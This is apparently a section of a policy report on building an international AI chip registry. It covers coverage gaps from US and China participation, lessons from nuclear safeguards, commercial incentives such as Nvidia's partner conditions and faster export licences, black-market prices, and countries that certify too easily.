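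Epoch AI worked out these shares mainly from customs records, which is possible because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. Smuggled and secretly made chips are harder to count. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because so little information about those clusters is public. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share at 15 percent in March 2025, but its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so today's lower figure does not show that China's share has fallen.

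### What a registry of two countries would show

If both countries declared all their chips, the registry would list about 82 percent of the world's AI compute. The registry's keeper could see who owned the largest clusters in either country and compare each side's declarations with factory records.

The registry's keeper would lose track of chips that went to a third country. It would know, for example, that an American company had sent 1,000 servers to Malaysia, but not whether they were still there. It could still match the serial numbers at each end of a smuggling route, such as the suspected one through Malaysia to China, even if Malaysia reported nothing.

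A complete registry would depend on Chinese owners declaring smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of the country's compute. At present they have good reason not to declare them. To get an honest count, the US government might have to promise not to punish the owners, which would be awkward while it was also trying to stop further smuggling.

The registry could cover chips outside the two countries if it were based on ownership as well as location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the United States could order them to register their chips abroad. An American cloud company's chips in Johor would then be registered even if Malaysia never joined, but the Malaysian company's eight H100s would not.

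### How large a run the missing chips could support

The total of 20 million H100-equivalents used in earlier sections counts chips sold by the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI estimates about 16 million were operating by then. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the largest data centres had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27 percent of the world's AI compute. This implies a world total of about 44 million. The estimate is rough, partly because some of those sites were still under construction, but it is close to what past growth would predict. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts that growth at about 3.3 times a year, which would turn 20 million at the end of December 2025 into about 40 million by the end of July 2026.

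If the United States and China registered all their chips and no other state did, about 7.9 million H100-equivalents, or 18 percent of the total, would remain unregistered. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in ninety days. The table gives the same calculation for smaller numbers of unregistered chips.

| Chips outside the registry | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents | FLOP in ninety days |
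|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the United States and China | 18% | 7.9 million | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |
| China's | 10% | 4.4 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| A medium-sized holder's | 1% | 440,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| A small holder's | 0.1% | 44,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| A very small holder's | 0.01% | 4,400 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

The first row is a theoretical maximum, since those chips belong to many owners in many countries and nobody could realistically use them all on one model. Even so, 18 percent of all the chips sold by the end of 2025 was about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, a large number given Epoch AI's best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at that time.

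A single large project is a more realistic test. The British company Nscale has planned to supply Microsoft with capacity from 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). If each is at least as fast as the previous generation, they amount to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the medium-sized holder in the table has. In ninety days, they could together train a model using about fourteen times the computation at which the 2023 executive order required training runs to be reported. The United States could ask Microsoft about the chips it rents from Nscale, but it would have no such source if Nscale's customer were European.

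Whether two states are enough for a cap depends on how high the cap is. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP in ninety days takes about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the world's total. Apart from the United States, only China clearly has that many, so an agreement between the two might hold for a while. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, takes only about 325 H100s.

A high cap would soon concern more than two countries. If world capacity keeps growing 3.3 times a year, 3.2 million H100-equivalents will be only about 2 percent of the total a year from now, and more states may have that many. Better algorithms would add to the problem. The United States and China could begin with a high cap between themselves, but would have to bring in other states before lowering it.

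### Warning systems and export enforcement

A registry meant only to warn governments about who could soon train an unusually capable model can have larger gaps. It needs good information about the largest clusters but can leave out most of the rest. Liang counts just over 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction, and only three of the top 60 are in China. The United States, China and a few other host countries could cover nearly all of them.

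Members of a warning system could also learn something about states that refused to join. Epoch AI made national estimates from customs records without those governments' cooperation, and satellite images can reveal the larger data centres. These sources would show when a state outside the system was acquiring enough chips to warrant questions, but not what it was training.

For export enforcement, BIS mostly needs help from countries where smugglers buy, store and reship American chips, such as Malaysia and Singapore, because their officials can visit warehouses and compel resellers to produce records. China's participation would help BIS trace chips, but no enforcement plan can depend on it, because the controls exist to keep chips away from Chinese buyers. Malaysia's absence would leave a serious gap in the chain of custody, while Brazil's might matter little until smugglers started routing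 chips through Brazil.

Smugglers would probably move to a country outside the registry once it became harder to work in Malaysia. BIS could respond by adding that country to the registry or restricting sales to it, which is easier than persuading every possible transit state to join at the start. A few missed shipments would also do less harm here than in a strict training agreement, because enforcement aims to reduce the flow of chips to prohibited buyers, which doesn't require stopping every shipment.

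### What nuclear safeguards suggest

Nuclear safeguards are the best-known model for checking a dangerous technology across many countries. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody has diverted it to make bombs. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals.

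The method is bookkeeping, much like the balance sheet for a million chips. Inspectors start with the material a site had at its last inventory, add deliveries, subtract shipments and compare the result with what they find. Chips are easier to count because each is a separate object with its own serial number. Plutonium in a processing plant is often dissolved in liquid, so the operator has to measure it, and every measurement has some error. The IAEA considers 8 kg of plutonium enough for one bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1 percent, its books could be wrong by 80 kg even if nobody has stolen any.

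This system took decades to develop. Governments agreed on the agency's statute in 1956 and completed a standard inspection agreement for the treaty's members in the early 1970s. Those inspections concentrated on material that states had declared. Iraq was a member and accepted them, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been running a secret weapons programme. Its main violation was at sites it had never declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger model agreement, which gives inspectors more access to undeclared places in states that accept it. Better monitoring of registered chips would similarly miss chips that were never registered.

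The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. All four have nuclear weapons. Even so, the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. That is some reason to hope that a chip registry could slow the spread of powerful AI even if some states stayed out. Scher and colleagues do not find this encouraging, because they think that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

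States can also accept inspections without joining the main treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but it allows IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI chips. It would matter far more for chips than in the nuclear case, because Taiwan packages nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips and Beijing would probably object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state.

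Chips differ from nuclear material in ways that make a registry harder to maintain. A bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1970, whereas the computation needed for a given AI model falls by a factor of about three each year. Instruments can detect the radiation from uranium and plutonium, but a chip in a box emits nothing that would reveal it. An H100 can switch from permitted to prohibited work within a day, while most reactor fuel needs further enrichment or chemical processing before anyone can make a bomb from it. A state can also copy a finished model at almost no cost, which it cannot do with a warhead.

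An AI chip usually becomes outdated within a few years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years, so old errors in chip records matter less over time. Chip production also depends on a few very complex factories, most of them outside China. A government setting up a chip registry therefore has a better starting point for its records than the IAEA did, but it has much less time to close the gaps.

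### American and Chinese positions

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly accepted joint verification of AI chips. In 2024 the two governments agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but their agreement involves no inspections. Most proposals for going further come from outside government. For example, the Center for American Progress urged both sides to use a US–China meeting planned for September 2026 to start gaining time for methods of controlling AI to catch up with its abilities.

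The United States treats chip checks as part of its own export controls. According to Fudan University, the Bureau of Industry and Security drafted a worldwide licensing rule in early 2026 that would have set lighter requirements for buyers of fewer than 1,000 GB300s and required larger buyers to get American approval first. For projects of more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer to invest in the American AI industry. Bloomberg reported the draft on 5 March. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect President Trump's views on export controls, and the administration had withdrawn it by 13 March.

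The Fudan article, published later that month, illustrates Chinese criticism of American-run controls, though it is a university's analysis and not a statement by the Chinese government. It describes the review of larger buyers as a "largely one-way transparency requirement", since buyers would have to tell the United States about their customers, business models and the models they run. American officials might also claim the right to enter data centres abroad and read their operating logs. The article argues that this would threaten the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security and turn its digital infrastructure into something like an American "enclave".

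The draft rule is gone, but much of this criticism also applies to the Chip Security Act. Fudan University argues that the act's location checks could bring even a European or Asian research institute within reach of American regulators. Supporters can reasonably reply that a rough location reveals much less than customer records do. They have a weaker answer to the complaint that only one government would make the rules and receive the results.

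A joint registry could meet that objection by giving both sides the same rights. Chinese inspectors would then visit data centres in Virginia, and Beijing would learn how many chips American companies had and where. Congress might find this harder to accept than the cost of the system. China would have to open its sites too, including some its government has never acknowledged.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, China already requires developers to register and test their models, and has done so without dramatically slowing innovation. But those developers report to their own government. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres could make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for sites the inspectors can enter, but neither government has offered the other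 such access.

Rivals have sometimes tested verification together before relying on it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but disagreed for years about how to measure an explosion. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with their own instruments, and the treaty took effect in 1990. A similar experiment with chips could start with one data centre in each country, where both sides would count the hardware and test the same power meters. Neither would have to reveal its other sites or agree to a limit on training first.

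## Making verified hardware worth more than unverified hardware

A registry could grow through trade if the companies and governments already taking part gave registered chips advantages that other chips did not get. It would not have to wait for the United States and China to accept each other's inspectors. The Malaysian company in Johor would register its eight H100s because a customer, a lender or Nvidia insisted on it, whether or not Malaysia had signed an agreement.

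Shops that accept cards already follow a rule like this. They have to meet a data-security standard that the card companies wrote and enforce by contract. No treaty requires it, and any shop can refuse, but a shop that refuses would have to do without card payments.

Registration would reinforce itself once enough owners had joined. When only a handful have registered, a customer that requires verified compute, such as a bank, has few sellers to choose from and pays more. As more owners register, verified compute becomes cheaper, so more customers require it, and the owners who stayed out are left with a smaller market. At the beginning, however, hardly any customers require it, and registering earns an owner almost nothing. The registry therefore needs at least one reward that is valuable from the first day and that a few companies or governments control.

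### What registered owners could get

| Reward | Who controls it | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Chip designers, and governments that license exports | Nvidia links partner status in Southeast Asia to monitoring |
| Faster export licences | BIS and its counterparts abroad | Security and reporting conditions on some large approvals |
| Customers | Cloud companies, AI developers, public agencies | Security reviews for US government cloud services, which do not cover who owns the chips |
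| Finance and insurance | Banks, insurers, government lenders | Loans with AI chips as collateral |
| Repairs and software | Chip designers and server makers | Nvidia's refusal to support diverted servers |

Access to new chips is the reward most likely to get a registry started. An owner who cannot buy them can keep running old ones but will gradually lose customers to faster competitors. Nvidia already attaches other conditions to its chips. It now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. It can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. Requiring a registry entry as well would be a small step.

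*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), includes a financial model that can be used to estimate the value of a faster export licence. In the model, a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life loses about $178 million if it opens three months late. Opening a year late costs it $543 million, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Such a site holds roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so three months are worth about $3,600 a chip. If BIS approved registered buyers three months sooner than others, many owners would consider that alone worth the paperwork. The model assumes a large company that pays from its own cash. A company that borrows could lose more, because interest accumulates during the delay and lenders may withdraw.

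BIS has attached reporting duties to licences before. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, provided the companies met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). Both companies have close ties to their governments, and a small buyer could not count on the same treatment. A published rule that registered buyers get an answer within, say, thirty days would be a much better incentive to register than negotiated deals.

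Customers can demand verification without any new law. American agencies generally have to use cloud services that have passed a federal security review called FedRAMP, and the government could add a registry check to that review. Large private customers probably matter more, because they rent so much capacity. For example, Microsoft could require registration in its contract with Nscale for 200,000 chips, which would cover more hardware than most national governments could by passing a law.

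Lenders have their own reasons to want a registry. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia chips as collateral. A lender in that position needs to know that the chips exist, that they are still in the building and that the borrower is their only owner. These facts make up most of a registry entry. If registration lowered the interest rate by one percentage point, the owner of a $25,000 H100 bought entirely on credit would save $250 a year. Insurers might also charge less for theft cover, since stolen chips would be harder to sell if any buyer could look them up.

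Repairs are the easiest benefit for the manufacturer to withhold. Nvidia has said it will not service or provide technical support for B300 systems moved to a prohibited region, according to 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026). If it extended that policy to unregistered chips and 5 percent of H100s failed each year, losing free replacements would cost an owner about $1,250 per chip annually. Software is harder to withhold because an owner can copy it from a registered machine, unless the update checks the chip's own key. Nvidia should still give security fixes to everyone, because an attacker could otherwise break into an unregistered cluster and steal a model that the registry was partly meant to keep under control.

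### When registering pays

Suppose customers are the only reason to register. An owner gains by registering a chip if

*s* × *m* × *R* > *C*

where *R* is the chip's yearly revenue and *s* is the share of that revenue from buyers who require verification. If the owner stays out, it can replace some of those buyers with others, and *m* is the part it cannot replace. *C* is the yearly cost of registering the chip.

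An H100 that rents for $2 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time earns $2 × 8,760 × 0.7 = $12,264 a year. If 40 percent of that comes from buyers who require verification, and the owner could replace only half of that income, not registering loses 0.4 × 0.5 × $12,264, or about $2,450 a year. An idle chip saves perhaps $150 of that in electricity, so registering pays if it costs less than about $2,300 a year. The 40 percent share and the half that can be replaced are only illustrations, and the result depends heavily on them.

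| Situation | *s* | *m* | Highest cost worth paying, per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few buyers require verification | 5% | 50% | $307 |
| The example above | 40% | 50% | $2,453 |
| Shortage of computing time | 40% | 10% | $491 |
| Surplus of computing time | 40% | 90% | $4,415 |

A shortage weakens customers' influence, because an owner who loses a bank as a customer can rent the same chips to someone on the waiting list. But it also makes an allocation of new chips more valuable, so Nvidia has the most influence when customers have the least. The market in late 2026 shows mixed signs of a shortage. Faisal reports that demand for new chips still exceeds supply, yet the American rental price of a B300, a newer Nvidia chip, fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. At the lower price and 70 percent use, a B300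 earns about $44,000 a year. With the same *s* and *m* as in the example, its owner could spend up to $8,800 a year on registration.

Registration is harder to justify for small companies because much of the cost is fixed. The company in Johor would gain at most $19,600 a year from registering its eight H100s, which would not pay for a compliance officer. An owner of 10,000 would gain $24.5 million. If compliance costs a fixed $100,000 a year, registration pays only for companies with more than about 40 chips. Exempting owners of fewer than 16 H100-equivalents would still leave companies with 16 to 40 chips worse off. The registry could help them by charging per chip and letting a data-centre landlord or server seller file reports for many small owners at once.

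Registration may also drive customers away. Nvidia has told its data-centre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Suppose an operator earns the full 49 percent from Chinese firms, would lose half of that business by registering, and could replace half of what it lost. After replacement, it would still lose about $1,500 per H100 each year, leaving $950 of its $2,450 gain to cover the costs of registering. The operator would lose fewer of these customers if the registry recorded owners and sites but left customer names with the operator.

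The calculation does not work for an owner who values secrecy above sales. A military laboratory sells no computing time, so *s* is zero and customers cannot influence the laboratory. It still needs new chips, and a supplier could accept a sealed registry entry or a total that the defence ministry confirms. A government hiding an illegal training programme would refuse even that, and inspectors would have to find its chips by other means.

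### Certifying whole countries

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) applies the same reasoning to governments. Under its proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states whose regulation of frontier AI met international standards. A new International AI Agency would help set the standards and monitor compliance. The agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without international safeguards. A state that did not meet the standards could change its laws and ask the members to reconsider.

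Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases. The first would establish unique identifiers and a chip registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second would add a chain of custody with random audits, and the third would add security features built into the chips. Members would withhold chips from non-participating states only in the fourth phase. This order makes sense because members cannot enforce such a ban until they know which chips are reaching whom.

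The agreement would need active support from only a few chip-producing states, which Belfield lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He expects them to join because they would not want a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut their own rules. Other states would join to keep buying chips. A government could stockpile chips before the ban started, but they would soon be out of date, so the threat of losing access would remain effective for longer than it would with a commodity that keeps its value.

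Belfield concedes that exclusion encourages smuggling, research into algorithms that need less compute, and domestic chip industries. It would also divide the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not, a longstanding complaint about the nuclear treaty. He replies that existing export controls already create these incentives, and that diversion was relatively small when he wrote. Diversion no longer looks small, since Epoch AI has estimated that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing capacity.

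His better argument is that the agreement would let China obtain chips if it accepted verification, whereas a ban offers it nothing. American policy has since moved slightly in this direction with the third-party review for H200 sales to China, which Newsday reported in January 2026. But that review cannot show where the chips go after they leave, and it does not depend on how China regulates AI.

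Trager, Harack and colleagues made a related proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies, and member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Member states could also refuse to export AI hardware to those jurisdictions. An import ban could influence a country that makes its own chips, while withholding foreign chips, as in Belfield's agreement, could not. But the ban would be much harder to enforce, because a customs officer can identify an H100 but can't tell whether a factory used AI from an uncertified jurisdiction to schedule its deliveries.

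A registry could use a narrower certificate than the one in either proposal. A state would qualify if it required owners to register their hardware, kept the entries current and let outside inspectors check a sample. Governments that disagree about how to regulate AI models might still accept those three duties. Companies in states that refused them should be able to register directly, as long as their government let inspectors visit. Otherwise a careful operator would lose its hardware supply because of a government it can't influence, and would have no reason to stay careful.

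### Nvidia's conditions

Nvidia's terms of business are the closest thing yet to a reward for verification. Computing providers in Southeast Asia reportedly must now join Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Nvidia says its later requirement for all neoclouds outside the United States is meant to help them prepare for BIS audits.

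The tool is free, so an owner mostly gives up staff time and some privacy. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional base in Malaysia. Rudometkin said that if a promise to use the tool helped the company get approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". His answer is consistent with the argument, though one executive's view is weak evidence about the whole market. Rudometkin also called the new export rules "another hurdle" and worried that they could vilify an entire region, because customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

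Nvidia's other decisions weaken this incentive. In late November it reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations*, 2026). If the halt includes monitored buyers, joining Fleet Intelligence won't get a Malaysian company any new chips until the halt ends. Nvidia could restore the incentive by resuming shipments to monitored companies first, once they have the necessary licences.

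The 49 percent limit on Chinese business rewards operators for having fewer Chinese customers rather than for verifying their hardware. An operator with poor records could satisfy it if 45 percent of its customers were Chinese, and perfect records would not help an operator with 55 percent. The Fleet Intelligence requirement does reward verification, but it applies only to foreign neoclouds, so a data centre in Texas could lose track of its chips without breaking it.

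Leaving these conditions to one company is also risky. Nvidia could relax them when sales are slow, and a neocloud that hands over its customer list may worry that Nvidia will use it to negotiate prices or win the customers for itself. An independent registry would reduce both problems. Nvidia would only need to know whether a buyer's entries were in order, and competitors such as AMD could apply the same condition to their own sales.

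### Rewards for siding with Washington

The United States has also organised its partners through Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on the supply chains for AI and other critical technologies. It includes 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). The European Union joined in June 2026 and committed to working with partners on AI and supply-chain security (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Because the group includes Taiwan and the Netherlands, its members could require registration for a large part of the world's chip supply.

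So far, membership mainly shows political alignment. Bean notes that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and point out that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries also signed a declaration in June that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. That would fit poorly with Belfield's plan, which gives chips to states because they regulate frontier AI. A registry might be easier to add, because governments could present it as a supply-chain measure without addressing the regulation of models.

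The American AI Exports Program is similar. President Trump ordered it created in July 2025 to help groups of companies sell complete packages of American chips, data systems, models and applications abroad. The packages the government selects can receive federal loans, guarantees and insurance. Sellers have to follow export controls and include security measures, but the program's main purpose is to get other countries to use American technology. The government could require registered chips in every package it finances, which would give buyers a financial reason to keep their entries accurate.

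Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies that would give allied investors faster approvals and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. Choosing members by political system would exclude the United Arab Emirates, one of the most attractive places to build, even if its data centres accepted more inspections than those of some members. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves estimate that a data centre there takes about 22 months to start operating, compared with 24 in the United States, and they rank both countries at the top for investment returns.

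Their domestic proposal is easier to adapt. They suggest that governments offer faster planning reviews to data centres that use clean energy or invest in the grid. A government could add chip registration to those criteria without joining any coalition. Developers would probably accept the requirement, since a year's delay is so expensive. The faster review would have to actually save them time, though, and in a country with a long queue for grid connections, faster planning approval would not shorten that queue.

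Making access to chips depend on political alignment does little to improve the quality of the records. A friendly government gets its chips even if its companies report carelessly, and an unfriendly one has no reason to let inspectors in. The approvals for G42 and Humain combined alignment with verification, since both companies had good relations with Washington but still had to report. To reward verification rather than alignment, a government would have to reject an ally that failed the checks and supply a non-aligned buyer that passed them.

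### The black market

China already has a separate market for unverified chips, and they sell at a premium rather than the intended discount. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that dealers there openly offer servers with eight B300 chips for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. 快科技 had put the price at about $1.1 million in June. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze also tripled the price of five-year-old A100 servers, to as much as $82,000.

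These prices show that exclusion works to some extent against Chinese developers. A server costs five times as much in Shenzhen as in the United States, and the developer may not be able to get it repaired. 方 reports that by early December some dealers had no B300s left and were steering buyers to the H200, H100 and A100.

The same prices give owners outside China a reason to sell. A dealer who buys a server for about $600,000 and sells it in Shenzhen for $3 million makes $2.4 million before expenses, or $300,000 a chip. That is 34 times the $8,800 a year that registration might be worth for a B300. Better enforcement strengthens the incentive, because each smuggling route that closes makes the remaining chips scarcer. Rewards can therefore persuade an ordinary cloud company to keep good records, but inspections and penalties are needed for anyone who has a buyer in Shenzhen.

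The November rule on remote access seems to have separated the two markets further. After BIS announced it, customers who could not buy the hardware turned to renting, and B300 rents inside China rose almost 10 percent from mid-November, according to 方, while American rents were falling. A few weeks of prices are weak evidence, but the difference is in the expected direction.

Operators may also be selling hardware that they can no longer rent to Chinese customers. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale and that the trading company GPU Mart attributes the surge to the rule. A Shenzhen vendor told the South China Morning Post that he also sells to Russians and Iranians. A registry would be most useful during a wave of resales like this, because many chips are changing hands at once and some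 of the buyers are likely to be fronts. A rule that reduces the value of chips in one place should therefore come with a duty to report where they go next.

### Rival suppliers

Owners could also avoid registration by buying chips from a company that does not require it. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to Reuters reporting that 方 summarises. They are responding to a ban and to encouragement from Beijing, so their decision does not show that ordinary customers would switch suppliers to avoid registration.

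A small registration cost should not drive many customers away. If work that costs $2 an hour on a registered H100 costs $2.50 on a rival's unregistered chips, a customer who switched would pay about $3,070 more a year for each H100 replaced, at 70 percent use. An operator could pass on the full cost of registration, even at $2,450 a chip, and still be cheaper than the rival. That advantage will shrink as Huawei's chips improve and become available in larger numbers, so there is good reason to keep registration cheap and avoid unrelated conditions, such as limits on customers' nationality.

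The registry could also admit chips from rival manufacturers such as Huawei. If buyers in participating markets treated a registered Huawei chip like a registered Nvidia one, Huawei would have a commercial reason to report its production. American policy currently makes this unlikely, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls. A registry that accepts only American chips can still help BIS enforce those controls, but it gives Chinese manufacturers no reason to take part.

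### States that certify too easily

If certificates bring in chips and investment, some governments will be tempted to issue them without strict checks. Shipping has had this problem for decades. Many owners register their ships in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, whatever their own nationality, and some countries have competed for registration fees by enforcing the rules loosely. Ports have responded by inspecting more of the ships registered in countries with poor records, which makes those ships more expensive to operate.

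Chip-producing states could do the same with outside checks. Suppose a country reports that its inspectors looked for 300 chips and found them all, but a joint team then looks for 299 and cannot find 12. About 4 percent of the country's chips are probably missing, and its own inspections were either careless or dishonest. Members could inspect more of its data centres at its expense, and suspend its certificate if the next sample was no better.

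Members might not be willing to suspend a country they wanted to keep as a friend, but aviation offers some encouragement. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. It downgraded Thailand, a US treaty ally, in 2015 and restored its rating in 2025. Malaysia lost its top rating in 2019 and regained it in 2022. In both cases a technical agency applied a published standard, and the penalty was limited enough that the US was willing to impose it. A chip registry could similarly stop new shipments to a country until that country corrected its records, while letting the chips already there keep running.
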